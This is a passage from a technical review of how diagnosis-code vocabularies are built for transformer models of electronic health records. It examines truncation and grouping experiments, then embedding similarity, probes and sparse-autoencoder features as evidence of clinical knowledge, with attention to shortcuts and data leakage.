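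Truncation can only merge codes that begin with the same characters. Curated groups can also merge codes that begin differently. The Clinical Classifications Software, originally from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sorts codes into far fewer, clinically meaningful categories. Phecodes do something similar, and *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* describes uses ranging from the analysis of radiographic images to the prediction of heart disease. BEHRT's 301 disease groups are a third such system. Pollington and colleagues found five studies that used the Clinical Classifications Software. They name truncation to between two and four characters as another common technique.

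Curated groups do not cover every diagnosis code. *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling* (2025) converts diagnoses to phecodes, but its mapping table had no phecode for some frequent ICD codes. Those codes stayed in the data unconverted, so the vocabulary mixes broad groups with individual codes.

A more flexible option is to roll up only the rare codes to their parents in the ICD tree. With a minimum of 100 patients, I21.0 would stay if 300 patients had it and become I21 if only 40 did. If I21 were also too rare, it would become I20–I25, the block for ischaemic heart diseases. This preserves the detail of common codes while keeping some information from rare ones. The drawback is that the vocabulary then depends on the hospital, since a code that is common at one may be rare at another.

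All these methods discard distinctions that can be medically important. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) compares 6,955 full ICD-9 codes with the 1,071 categories that remain after truncation to three digits. Truncation gives the same code, 250 (diabetes), to well-controlled type 2 diabetes and to type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. It also gives the same code, 427 (heart rhythm disorders), to a harmless fast heartbeat and to ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes if untreated.

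The information lost to truncation depends on where the classification draws its category boundaries. ICD-10 puts type 1 and type 2 diabetes in separate categories (E10 and E11), so truncation no longer confuses them. But it turns I25.2, a healed heart attack, into I25, which covers chronic ischaemic heart disease in general. It also keeps I21 and I22 apart, although both stand for acute heart attacks and differ mainly in whether the patient had another one in the previous 28 days. A model meant to identify heart attacks would benefit from roughly the reverse, with healed heart attacks kept separate and the two acute categories merged.

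### Do coarser codes predict better?

*Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (Dippel, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of vocabulary sizes. It studied 42,820 patients in Sweden after their first hospital diagnosis of heart failure, and predicted death within a year (24.8% of patients) and clinical instability, a type of unplanned readmission (39.7%). It trained the same models with 1,343 three-character diagnosis codes and with 4,500 four-character ones, and kept the other inputs the same, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures.

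The table gives AUPRC. BERT, XLNet, ModernBERT and Llama are transformers. Mamba and Mamba2 read sequences without attention. XGBoost is given only how often each code or other entry occurs.

| Model | Death, 3 characters | Death, 4 characters | Instability, 3 characters | Instability, 4 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.525 | 0.524 | 0.519 | 0.523 |
| BERT | 0.540 | 0.522 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
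| XLNet | 0.558 | 0.540 | 0.529 | 0.535 |
| ModernBERT | 0.557 | 0.546 | 0.534 | 0.533 |
| Llama | 0.574 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.550 |
| Mamba | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.544 |
| Mamba2 | 0.572 | 0.559 | 0.542 | 0.536 |

Every model predicted death better with the shorter codes, by 0.011 on average. The results for instability are mixed. Dippel and colleagues also ran the comparison with laboratory results and other measurements sorted into five ranges instead of ten. Six of the seven models still predicted death better with the shorter codes, but six of the seven predicted instability better with the longer codes.

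The differences between short and long codes are small compared with the uncertainty. Llama's 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from 0.550 to 0.599 with short codes and from 0.541 to 0.592 with long ones. The models were tested on the same patients, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but establishing one would require a paired test. Switching from BERT to Llama while keeping the short codes improved AUPRC for deaths by 0.034, about three times the average gain from truncation.

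Dippel and colleagues suggest that finer codes add noise instead of predictive power. That seems reasonable for predicting deaths in this cohort, because the patients all have heart failure and the models also receive laboratory results and vital signs, which may supply some of the information about severity that truncation removes. A model given only diagnosis codes might lose more predictive power from truncation.

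A smaller vocabulary is not always better. *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* (2025) presents MedTok, which represents medical codes with tokens from a learned list of adjustable length. When MedTok was combined with TransformEHR, average performance on two versions of the Boston database improved as the list grew and was best at 12,000 tokens. On EHRSHOT, whose patients have longer histories, it was best at 21,000. The paper explains the optimum of 12,000 as a balance between covering the medical vocabulary and avoiding overfitting, which would also explain why the best length depends on the data.

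Models can also get some of the benefit of merging codes without losing the detail. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) added a vector for the three-character category to each full code's vector. This raised AUROC for readmission from 0.681 to 0.692 but made no difference on intensive care data from other hospitals.

### When a smaller vocabulary means longer histories

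Splitting tokens into parts also shrinks a vocabulary, but with quite different effects. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of encoding a measurement. Joint encoding uses a single token for "blood glucose in the third of ten ranges". Factorized encoding uses one token for blood glucose and another for the third range, and all tests share the same ten range tokens. Factorized encoding made the vocabulary 2.3 to 3.0 times smaller but nearly doubled the number of tokens in the data.

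Guo and colleagues pretrained eight transformers on the records of about 2 million patients at a children's hospital in Toronto, one for each combination of the two encodings, two ways of representing time, and including or leaving out steps such as ordering a test. They then froze the models and used logistic regression on their vectors for 74 prediction tasks. The smaller vocabulary did worse on 73 of the 74, with an average AUROC 0.008 lower (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.009).

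The gap remained when Guo and colleagues gave both versions the same number of clinical events, so it does not seem to arise because longer sequences leave less room for a patient's history. When the tokens contained only codes, the two encodings performed about equally. Adding measured values improved the joint version by 0.009 and the factorized version hardly at all. The factorized version's disadvantage therefore seems to come from having to learn what a shared range token means after each test, since a high range means something different after glucose than after creatinine, a marker of kidney function.

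This is good evidence that a smaller vocabulary can hurt, but it is little evidence about merging diagnoses. A diagnosis code has no measured value to split off, so the two encodings treat it the same way, and their equal scores with codes alone are expected. More broadly, the study supports judging a vocabulary by whether each token stands for something the model would otherwise have to work out from limited data, rather than by the number of tokens.

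Guo and colleagues also applied the Toronto models to adult patients in MIMIC-IV. The models had no token for 69.8% of the events in that dataset, and for more than 85% of the events that consist only of a code. The best transferred model still had an average AUROC of 0.815 over 13 tasks, compared with 0.842 for the best model they trained on MIMIC-IV. Ten of the 13 tasks were to predict abnormal laboratory results, so much of this performance may have come from the measurements that the model still had tokens for. Coarser diagnosis codes might overlap better between hospitals, but this experiment did not include them.

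### BiPETE and the combined claim

People sometimes argue that transformers get high AUROC and AUPRC without learning what codes mean, that their attention is skewed towards frequent codes, that they overfit, and that a smaller vocabulary fixes this. Among the studies, BiPETE comes closest to supporting all these claims together. The table shows its results, as percentages, for the depression cohort, where 20.6% of people developed the disorder.

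| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| BiPETE | 96.5 | 93.2 |
| BiPETE with only the days between visits | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| BiPETE with only the order of visits | 88.3 | 77.3 |
| Recurrent network | 85.2 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | 83.5 | 67.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 77.2 | 46.7 |

Lee and colleagues write that BiPETE found patterns that separate the two groups "without learning the semantic meaning of the tokens". They think training on a single outcome, without pretraining, is unlikely to produce meaningful embeddings. They also say that truncating the diagnosis codes made learning easier. Without truncation, they argue, these codes would have dominated the vocabulary, drawn attention away from medication and laboratory tests, and led to overfitting.

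These statements are plausible, but Lee and colleagues present them as an interpretation, not as an experimental result. They compared versions of BiPETE that represent time differently, all with truncated codes. They report no run with all 32,662 codes, so the smaller vocabulary has no baseline. Their attention maps show only one patient and only the truncated version. They do not report checking whether related diseases ended up close together in the embeddings.

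The reported skew is towards diagnoses as a class, compared with medication and tests, rather than towards frequent codes. The published counts give some reason to doubt that truncation reduces it much. Diagnoses would have made up about 91% of the vocabulary before truncation and made up 33% afterwards, but they still accounted for 66% of the tokens in patients' histories. Truncation shortens the list of distinct codes but leaves most of the entries in a history. A model that gave every token equal attention would therefore still give diagnoses about two thirds of its attention.

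So the combined claim, that the problem is overfitting and that a smaller vocabulary cures it, has not been tested directly. That would require training the same model on the full and the reduced vocabulary, with everything else fixed, and comparing held-out scores, the gap between training and validation performance, and an attention measure that corrects for code frequency.

Overfitting also cannot explain BiPETE's high scores, because they come from people it was not trained on. If the model learned no clinical meaning, it must have learned something else that predicts the outcome in new patients from the same source, which suggests a shortcut. The shortcut may involve the time between visits. A model given the order of visits but not the number of days between them had an AUROC of 88.3%, and adding the days raised it to 96.5%.

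Visit timing could reflect illness, since people often seek care more frequently when a problem is getting worse. It could also reflect how Lee and colleagues selected the histories. They used the visits leading up to the diagnosis for people who developed a disorder, and the most recent visits on record for everyone else. The spacing of visits might differ between these two sets of histories for reasons unrelated to health. This is speculation, but if it were right, merging diagnosis codes would not help.

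BiPETE's results in the smaller PTSD cohort are also puzzling. Naive Bayes, a simple method that uses only which codes are present, had an AUROC of 93.6%, not far below BiPETE's 96.5%, while logistic regression with the same input reached only 84.0%. The naive Bayes result varied a lot between the five test groups (its standard deviation was 5.4 points), so it may not be reliable. If it holds up, a model can capture much of the signal in that cohort without an attention mechanism.

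Lee and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which tokens mattered. For each token, they divided its average attribution among correctly identified cases by its average among correctly identified controls, and interpreted a ratio above 1 as a sign of higher risk. They excluded tokens whose averages had opposite signs, but not tokens whose averages were both negative. A token that lowers the prediction by 0.04 in cases and by 0.02 in controls therefore gets a ratio of 2 and counts as a risk marker, although it lowers the predicted risk in both groups.

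This makes their lists hard to interpret. The signs of lower risk include naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with a ratio of 0.01, and the antibiotic cefazolin. Lee and colleagues explain this by citing the success of naloxone programmes in preventing deaths and laboratory research on antibiotics and addiction. But hospitals also give cefazolin before operations and keep naloxone ready for patients on opioid painkillers, so both drugs could instead mark people who had surgery, and we can't tell from the ratios which explanation is right.

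### What an improvement would show

Even if the smaller vocabulary performed clearly better in the missing comparison, that would not show that the model had learned more clinical meaning. Merging codes, as with BEHRT's 301 disease groups, gives the model relations that it did not have to learn. After truncation, I21.0 and I21.9 share one row of the embedding table, so the model treats them identically before it has processed any patient records.

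To help explain such a gain, researchers could run a control that merges codes at random into groups with the same numbers of patients as the clinical groups. If random groups helped as much, the benefit would come entirely from having more patients per token, as in the calculation with ten unrelated codes. If clinical groups helped more, the difference would measure the value of the medical knowledge in the grouping. Neither result would show that the model had learned the relations inside the groups, though it might still learn relations between them.

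More even attention would be no better as evidence, because merging codes changes the measurements even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose I10 (high blood pressure) receives total attention of 100, three type 2 diabetes codes receive 60, 50 and 40, and two rare codes that share a category receive 5 each. Merging the diabetes codes into E11 gives a total of 150, and merging the rare codes gives 10.

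| Measure | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the top token | 38% | 58% |
| Highest total divided by lowest | 20 | 15 |

Attention has become more concentrated by the first measure and more even by the second, although every entry in every patient's history has the same attention weight as before. If merging doesn't change these weights, the share of the top token, or of the top ten, cannot fall. Anyone who reports that attention became more even after a vocabulary reduction needs to say which measure they used and how it would have changed if the model had stayed the same.

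Merging codes can remove some shortcuts, and scores are most misleading when it does. Suppose two hospitals treat equally severe heart attacks, but one records the exact type, such as I21.0, and the other always uses the unspecified I21.9. More patients die at the second hospital because it is short of staff. A model trained on full codes can use I21.9 as a sign of the second hospital and predict a higher risk, which improves its AUROC on new patients from these two hospitals. Truncating both codes to I21 removes this clue. The AUROC may fall, even though the model now depends less on how staff record a heart attack and will probably do better at a third hospital that uses I21.9 for other reasons.

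## Do the model's internal representations reflect medicine?

In the two-hospital example, a model's AUROC fell even though the model came to depend less on recording habits. Because scores can mislead in this way, researchers also look inside models for signs of medical knowledge. The simplest place to look is the embedding table, which holds one fixed vector per code. If I21 (acute myocardial infarction) and I22 (a second infarction within 28 days) have similar vectors, the model may have reached level 3, where its internal vectors reflect medical relations. But vectors can also be similar because the codes are equally common, because the same clinics record them, or because the software included the shared characters "I2" in the model's input.

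### Measuring how close two codes are

Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors gives a number that depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with (3, 1) for I21, (2, 1) for I22 and (−1, 3) for S62, a wrist fracture. I21 and I22 would then have a similarity of 0.99, and I21 and S62 would have a similarity of 0.

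Similarities between a trained model's code vectors need to be compared with those between random vectors. For random vectors with d entries, similarities average 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.06 for the 288 entries in BEHRT. But in a large vocabulary, some vectors will be much more similar than that by chance. Among 1,900 random vectors with 288 entries, the one closest to the vector for I10 (high blood pressure) would typically have a similarity to it of about 0.2. So every code has nearest neighbours even before training, and a reader can usually think of a medical reason for them.

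Researchers often view the whole table at once with t-SNE, which arranges the codes on a plane so that close neighbours mostly stay close. They colour each dot by ICD chapter and judge by eye whether the colours separate. t-SNE can badly distort the distances between far-apart groups, so the plot shows little about how those groups are related.

Researchers can also score clusters by having an algorithm group the vectors without seeing the ICD classification, then comparing the groups with the ICD's classes. Homogeneity (h) is 1 if each group contains codes from only one class, and completeness (c) is 1 if all the codes in each class are in a single group. Putting every code in its own group would give perfect homogeneity but poor completeness, so the V-measure combines the two as 2hc/(h + c).

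All comparisons with the ICD assume that its tree is the right standard. ICD-10 lists type 2 diabetes (E11) among the endocrine diseases and retinal damage from diabetes (H36.0) among the eye diseases. A model that placed these two codes together because one condition causes the other would score lower on these comparisons, even though it had learned something true.

### BEHRT and four other methods

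In BEHRT's original plots, Li and colleagues found that related diseases mostly lay near one another. A later comparison from the same research group gives a more mixed picture. Ayala Solares, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning in Electronic Health Records through Clinical Concept Embedding*, trained five methods on the records of 3.1 million British patients, with 1,899 diagnosis codes. Besides BEHRT, they used:

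- CBOW, which predicts a code from the codes around it
- CBOWA, a version of CBOW that takes account of time
- an autoencoder, which compresses a patient's code counts into ten numbers and tries to reconstruct them
- neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which learns to tell real records from invented ones.

In the t-SNE plots, BEHRT and CBOWA formed the most compact clusters that matched ICD chapters. The table shows each method's three nearest neighbours of I10, with their cosine similarities, and how well a small network predicted hypertension when its first layer was initialised with that method's embeddings.

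| Method | Closest codes to I10 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| CBOWA | Hypertensive heart disease (0.79), lipid disorders (0.78), angina (0.76) | 14.2% |
| CBOW | Hypertensive heart disease (0.51), abnormal enzyme levels (0.47), arthrosis of several joints (0.44) | 15.1% |
| Autoencoder | Lipid disorders (0.96), adverse effects of cardiovascular drugs (0.95), hypertensive heart disease (0.93) | 8.5% |
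| NCF | Other arthrosis (0.96), lipid disorders (0.95), soft tissue disorders (0.95) | 11.9% |
| BEHRT | Self-poisoning with sedatives and similar drugs (0.28), Down syndrome (0.26), glaucoma (0.25) | 15.4% |
| Random starting vectors | – | 12.7% |

BEHRT has the strangest nearest neighbours but also the highest average precision, slightly above CBOW's. The autoencoder's neighbours would look sensible to a cardiologist, but its embeddings predicted hypertension less well than random starting vectors did.

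BEHRT's similarities are also low. By chance alone, the closest neighbour would have a similarity of about 0.2 for vectors with 288 entries, and about 0.3 for vectors with 110, the length used for CBOW. Ayala Solares and colleagues attribute the odd list to BEHRT's difficulty with rare conditions. That explanation fits self-poisoning and Down syndrome, both rare codes.

It does not fit epilepsy, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, hypothyroidism, depression and schizophrenia, which are also among the ten nearest. One possible explanation is that British general practices have been paid to keep registers of these conditions and review the patients, as they have for hypertension. These payments could give the codes a similar pattern of use. Nobody has tested this for BEHRT, but the experts who reviewed the lists noticed that some patterns seemed related to how the health system records diseases.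 BEHRT's neighbours for abdominal pain make better sense, and include anaemia, diseases of the rectum and non-infectious gastroenteritis.

NCF's embeddings can be similar because codes are common rather than because they are medically related. The most common codes had very similar embeddings. Abdominal pain, for example, had a similarity of 0.98 with back pain, rashes and colds. This probably comes from the training task, which was to tell real records from invented ones. The invented records contained randomly chosen diseases, most of them rare, so a common code was a good sign that a record was real. NCF could therefore do well by learning how common each code is. Its embeddings were also stable over ten training runs, so stability does not show that embeddings reflect medical meaning.

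Ayala Solares and colleagues also checked the embeddings against published lists of related diseases, counting how many pairs were among each other's nearest neighbours. With random vectors, about 2% of pairs would be among each other's 20 nearest neighbours. BEHRT, CBOW and CBOWA did better than the autoencoder and NCF. Two of the lists came from hospital or national health records, so agreement with them mainly shows that the embeddings capture which codes occur together (level 2). A third list, drawn from the medical literature, includes 724 pairs in which one disease causes the other, so it comes closer to testing level 3. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so even a perfect result could not show that the model had learned which disease was the cause.

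### Clusters and accuracy can come apart

In *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained six models on 7,499 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, to predict the categories of diagnoses at the next visit. They then used t-SNE to plot each model's embeddings of 2,000 codes. Only GRAM, which builds each code's vector partly from its parents in a disease hierarchy, produced clusters they could interpret. None of the six models is a transformer, although four use some form of attention.

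Ma and colleagues also trained the models on insurance claims from 4,925 patients in a heart failure dataset. The table shows precision among each model's top five predictions.

| Model | Clusters in MIMIC-III plot | MIMIC-III | Heart failure claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, latest visit only | No | 69.4% | 44.5% |
| Recurrent network | No | 66.2% | 48.9% |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 65.0% | 49.8% |
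| Dipole | No | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| RETAIN | No | 68.4% | 37.5% |
| GRAM | Yes | 68.9% | 53.4% |

On MIMIC-III, the simplest model did slightly better than GRAM on average, even though its embeddings formed no visible clusters. But it made no correct predictions for the rarest quarter of categories, where GRAM did best of the six models. GRAM also led clearly on the insurance claims, but the plots cover only MIMIC-III, so they don't show whether the other models' embeddings were also disorganised on the claims. GRAM's clusters reflect the hierarchy it received as input, so they aren't evidence that it discovered medical relations.

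Bornet, Proios and colleagues report the opposite case, good clusters with weaker predictions, in *Comparing neural language models for medical concept representation and patient trajectory prediction*. They trained three older embedding methods on 431,231 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, including diagnoses, procedures, medication and abnormal laboratory results. Word2vec learns to predict the tokens near a given token. GloVe learns from counts of how often tokens occur in the same stay. FastText works like word2vec but also uses pieces of each code, two to five characters long.

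Bornet and colleagues then tested whether tumour codes clustered by their second character, for example with all codes beginning with C5 in one group. They gave the clustering algorithm the correct number of groups.

| V-measure for tumour codes | word2vec | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vectors, 512 entries | 0.053 | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| After t-SNE, 2 entries | 0.451 | 0.880 | 0.243 |

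FastText matches the ICD best by far, but much of its score comes from the spelling of the codes, because its input includes character pieces such as "C5". Word2vec's 0.451 is more interesting because that model doesn't use the characters and could only have learned those groups from hospital records. However, that result depends heavily on t-SNE. In the full space the score was almost zero, perhaps because clustering algorithms often work poorly with hundreds of dimensions.

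FastText did show small signs of level 3, because it learned some things that the characters in the codes don't reveal. It separated breast cancer (C50) from cancers of the female genital organs (C51–C58), although all these codes begin with C5. It also placed C80 with the neighbouring codes for secondary and ill-defined cancers, which begin with C7.

The ranking changed when Bornet and colleagues predicted patients' outcomes, with word2vec and GloVe consistently beating fastText. Word2vec reached AUROCs of 0.80 for long stays, 0.63 for readmission and 0.88 for death. The figure for death is surely too high, because the input included diagnosis codes that the hospital assigned after the stay. The method was also crude, because they averaged the vectors of a patient's tokens and checked whether the result lay closer to the vector for "dead" or "alive". A trained classifier might rank the three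 methods differently. FastText also did better on some other tasks, such as predicting broad types of procedure.

Bornet and colleagues suggest that following the hierarchy so closely makes fastText worse at predicting outcomes. That is plausible, because the ICD mostly groups diseases by body system or cause, not by how dangerous they are. Heart failure (I50) shares a chapter with varicose veins (I83), while liver failure (K72) is in a different one. A model would predict death better if it represented heart failure and liver failure as similar.

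So a high AUROC does not guarantee that a model's embeddings are medically organised, nor does a tidy plot of them guarantee good predictions. A poor match with the ICD does not prove that the model uses a shortcut either, since there can be good medical reasons to depart from the ICD. Medical organisation and prediction can also improve together. In *METHOD*, Qian and Ibrahim (2025) report that their transformer preserves clinical hierarchies better than ETHOS, an earlier model, and also predicts better on MIMIC-IV. Both models use a vocabulary whose structure follows medical classifications, so part of the hierarchy was present before training.

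### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The embedding table contains only the initial vector a transformer uses for each diagnosis code. The vectors in later layers also depend on the rest of the patient's history, so researchers need other tools to study them.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while the model stays frozen. The probe predicts whatever they want to find in the vectors, such as whether a patient has ever had a heart attack. If it works on new patients, the vectors contain that information. Beaney and colleagues used a probe like this when they predicted events from frozen BEHRT vectors.

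A probe can succeed even when the model has learned nothing about medicine. Suppose researchers test whether a linear probe can separate heart diseases from all other diseases in BEHRT's embedding table, which has 301 disease codes with 288 numbers each. The probe has a weight for each of the 288 numbers plus a constant, which is almost always enough to split 301 random points into any two groups without error. It would therefore separate heart diseases even in an untrained table, and it would separate 30 randomly chosen codes just as easily. A fair test uses codes that the probe did not see in training and compares the result with that from an untrained table. Even then, success shows only that the table contains the information, which the output layer may not use.

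A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers first break the internal vectors into parts and then try to work out what each part stands for. In simplified form, it computes

z = T(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is an internal vector of, say, 256 numbers. The matrix W and the constants b turn it into a much longer list of, say, 4,096 scores. T sets every score below its threshold to zero, leaving perhaps 15 or 20 components active. Each column of D is a vector of 256 numbers, and ĥ is the sum of the active components' columns, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant vector c. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while penalising the number of active components, which researchers call features.

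For the invented patient's I25 token, the result might be 2.0 times one column, plus 0.7 times another and some smaller terms. If the first feature is active on every I25 token and the second only when the patient has an earlier I21, researchers might name them "chronic heart disease" and "after a heart attack", but these names are guesses that need testing.

The usual tests of the names given to a model's internal features can be too easy to pass. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to recognise where in a text the feature was active. For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as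 well for the random copies as for the trained network, though the difference was larger for small models.

This is probably because even a random network turns the same word into a consistent vector, so a sparse autoencoder can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. The networks did differ in later layers, where features in trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

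This matters even more for diagnosis codes, because every token already has a medical name. A feature that is active only on I21 would get the label "heart attack" and a perfect score, even in a model that had never processed a patient record. Such a feature would be evidence of level 1, meaning that the model can tell codes apart.

### Does a feature respond to more than the code itself?

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) designed their analysis in *TRAIL-UKB* around a closely related problem. People with a given diagnosis tend to be of a similar age and have similar other diseases, so a feature that only detects the diagnosis will also seem to respond to age and those diseases. They trained a two-layer transformer on UK Biobank data, with 5.1 million first diagnoses from 502,383 participants. When they hid a diagnosis, the model's top prediction was correct 18.3% of the time. They then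 used sparse autoencoders on the two layers, which produced 7,712 features that were active at least once. Replacing either layer's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions left the model's top prediction unchanged at over 98% of positions, so the reconstructions lost little of what mattered for these predictions.

For each feature, Antal and colleagues compared the context in which it was active with the context to be expected from its diagnoses alone:

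expected rate = Σ (share of activation on code t) × (usual rate of the context for code t)

The sum runs over all codes t. Suppose 80% of a feature's total activation falls on K21 (acid reflux) and 20% on K30 (indigestion). If 30% of reflux events and 40% of indigestion events belong to people who also have gastritis, the expected rate of gastritis is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 32%. An observed rate of 33% would mean the feature is unrelated to gastritis beyond what the two codes imply. A rate of 90% would mean the model represents these patients differently when they have gastritis.

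One real feature had 98.6% of its activation on reflux (K21). For 99.6% of that activation, the person's record also contained gastritis or duodenitis (K29), compared with an expected 31.2%. The model therefore represents reflux differently when K29 is also on record.

Antal and colleagues tested this by editing records. Adding an earlier K29 code switched the feature on in 98.4% of 128 records. In another 128 records, they deleted any earlier K29 codes, and the feature stayed active in 68.0%, or 87 records. But 86 of the 128 had no earlier K29 to delete and were left unchanged, so the feature must have switched off in 41 of the 42 records that were edited.

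This is strong evidence for level 2. It is less clearly evidence for level 3, because doctors often diagnose both conditions during the same stomach examination. The feature could reflect a link between the diseases or mark people who have had that examination.

Other features depend on age or season. One feature responds to appendicitis in people under about 30. Moving the diagnosis to age 60 switched it off in all 51 edited records, and moving diagnoses in older patients to age 20 switched it on in 96.1%. Another feature responds mainly to asthma first recorded in spring. Moving these diagnoses to February switched it off in only about a quarter of cases, so it depends less strongly on season than the first does on age.

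### Features that track the record-keeping

One of the clearest features has no medical content. Self-reported diagnoses account for 98.6% of its activation, which is concentrated on 1 July, apparently a placeholder for unknown dates. Moving the diagnoses to 15 June switched the feature off every time, and moving other events to 1 July switched it on in 90.6% of cases.

The second layer also contains features that are best described by where a diagnosis was recorded, such as in general practice. Antal and colleagues never gave the model that information, so it must have inferred the source from dates and codes. Shmatko and colleagues had already seen the effects of such inference in the predictions of Delphi-2M, which was trained on the same cohort.

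Calendar dates improved the model's predictions more than ages did. Antal and colleagues tried different inputs in a larger version of the model and measured its validation loss, where lower is better. The loss was 3.786 with neither ages nor dates, 3.510 with ages only and 3.341 with dates only. Since the model also receives the date of birth, the dates contain all the information that ages do. The extra improvement from dates must come from the calendar itself, which can reveal seasons but also changes in coding and placeholder dates. Removing the ICD blocks and chapters did not increase the loss (3.338, compared with 3.345 for the full input).

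The model in the atlas received each code's block and chapter as input, so a feature that groups related codes may just reflect that input. Antal and colleagues also did not repeat the analysis on an untrained transformer, the control that Heap and colleagues recommend. Many features can be explained without any learning. Of the 7,167 features active enough to study, 2,037 follow a level 1 rule, which amounts to "the token is this code". The share of features whose rules involve other diagnoses rose from 16.0% in the first layer to 33.3% in the second, as one would expect if the model were combining information about a patient across layers.

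The features also vary between training runs. Antal and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoders three times on the same transformer. Among features with at least 100 activations, 53.0% had a match in at least one other run and 36.8% had matches in all three. These percentages give stable features more weight, because a feature that appears in three runs counts three times. If each set of matching features is counted once, only 29.9% appeared in two or more runs. The reflux, asthma, appendicitis and 1 July features appeared in all three.

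Antal and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's output. They hid a diagnosis and added a feature's column of D to the model's internal vector at that position. For asthma, reflux and appendicitis, adding the column raised the model's score for the matching disease, and subtracting it lowered the score. Adding the column also raised the score when the hidden diagnosis was something else. The features can therefore influence predictions, but the experiment did not switch off a naturally active feature, which would test more directly whether the model relies on it.

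### What a depression score rests on

Antal and colleagues then used the model to classify treatment-resistant depression. They had no record of whether treatment worked, so they counted people as cases if their prescriptions showed at least two switches between different antidepressants, each taken long enough for a proper course. Of 14,905 eligible people, 968 (6.5%) met this definition. The table gives results for the 2,980 people in the test set, where chance-level AUPRC is 0.062.

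| Input or model | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and birth year | 0.069 | 0.536 |
| The same, plus which codes are present | 0.081 | 0.551 |
| The same, plus summaries of number, timing and source of diagnoses | 0.111 | 0.625 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 0.124 | 0.643 |
| Transformer's own internal vectors | 0.127 | 0.655 |
| Fine-tuned transformer with recurrent network | 0.135 | 0.678 |

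The sparse autoencoder version clearly scores higher than the presence of codes, with an AUPRC of 0.124 against 0.081. But simple summaries of how many diagnoses a person has, when they were made and who recorded them achieve about 70% of that gain without a transformer. The remaining difference of 0.013 could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.040). The transformer's own vectors and the fine-tuned version had significantly higher AUROCs than the summaries, so the transformer probably adds something.

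The input was each person's complete diagnosis history, which can include diagnoses made after the antidepressant switches, so none of these scores measures prediction in advance. For example, an anxiety code might have helped to foresee the switches, or a doctor might have added it afterwards because the treatment kept failing.

Because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of features, Antal and colleagues could rewrite the classifier's score exactly as a sum of feature contributions. Among the ten features they chose to display, those for anxiety, back pain, obesity and events dated between 1997 and 2005 raise the score, while one for diagnoses recorded in general practice lowers it. The date feature may have little to do with depression, because a person needs at least three courses of antidepressants in the practice's records to count as a case, and a longer record gives more opportunity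 to reach that number.

This method shows medical and recording-related signals side by side in one score. It can't show how the score would change if a patient's condition changed while the recording stayed the same, so it doesn't reach level 4.

### Features that combine many kinds of event

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (May 2026) examined FlatASCEND, a GPT-style model with 14.5 million parameters. FlatASCEND's tokens include laboratory results and drugs as well as diagnoses, so the study is only indirect evidence about models that use diagnosis codes alone.

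In a dataset of 19,000 outpatients, FlatASCEND's features responded to more types of token in deeper layers. At the input layer, 45.7% of features responded to only one type, and the average was 2.9 types. By layer 6, only 0.5% responded to a single type, and the average was 29.9. Heap and colleagues saw features broaden this way in trained language models but not in random ones, so the pattern suggests that FlatASCEND learned to combine events. A comparison with an untrained copy of FlatASCEND would have made this more certain.

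Some of the combinations look medical. One feature in the intensive care data responds most to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. This feature was the strongest single predictor of death. Another responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors use together to sedate patients on ventilators. Both features show level 2. The sedation feature could reflect what doctors do in intensive care just as well as any knowledge of the drugs.

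Only 21% of the layer-6 features reappeared across three training runs with different random starting points, so individual examples should be interpreted with caution. The features also lost information. The table compares AUROCs for predicting death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data.

| Input to logistic regression | MIMIC-IV | eICU (208 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.836 | 0.871 |
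| Original internal vectors | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| Token counts | 0.864 | 0.827 |

On MIMIC-IV, the sparse features did worse than simple token counts, while the original vectors did much better than either. The features that researchers could inspect therefore lacked most of what gave the transformer its advantage there. With the full record, which includes events close to death, the sparse features scored higher than the original vectors (0.997 against 0.975). Sparse features seem to preserve single, telling events well, and leakage through such events raises scores the most.

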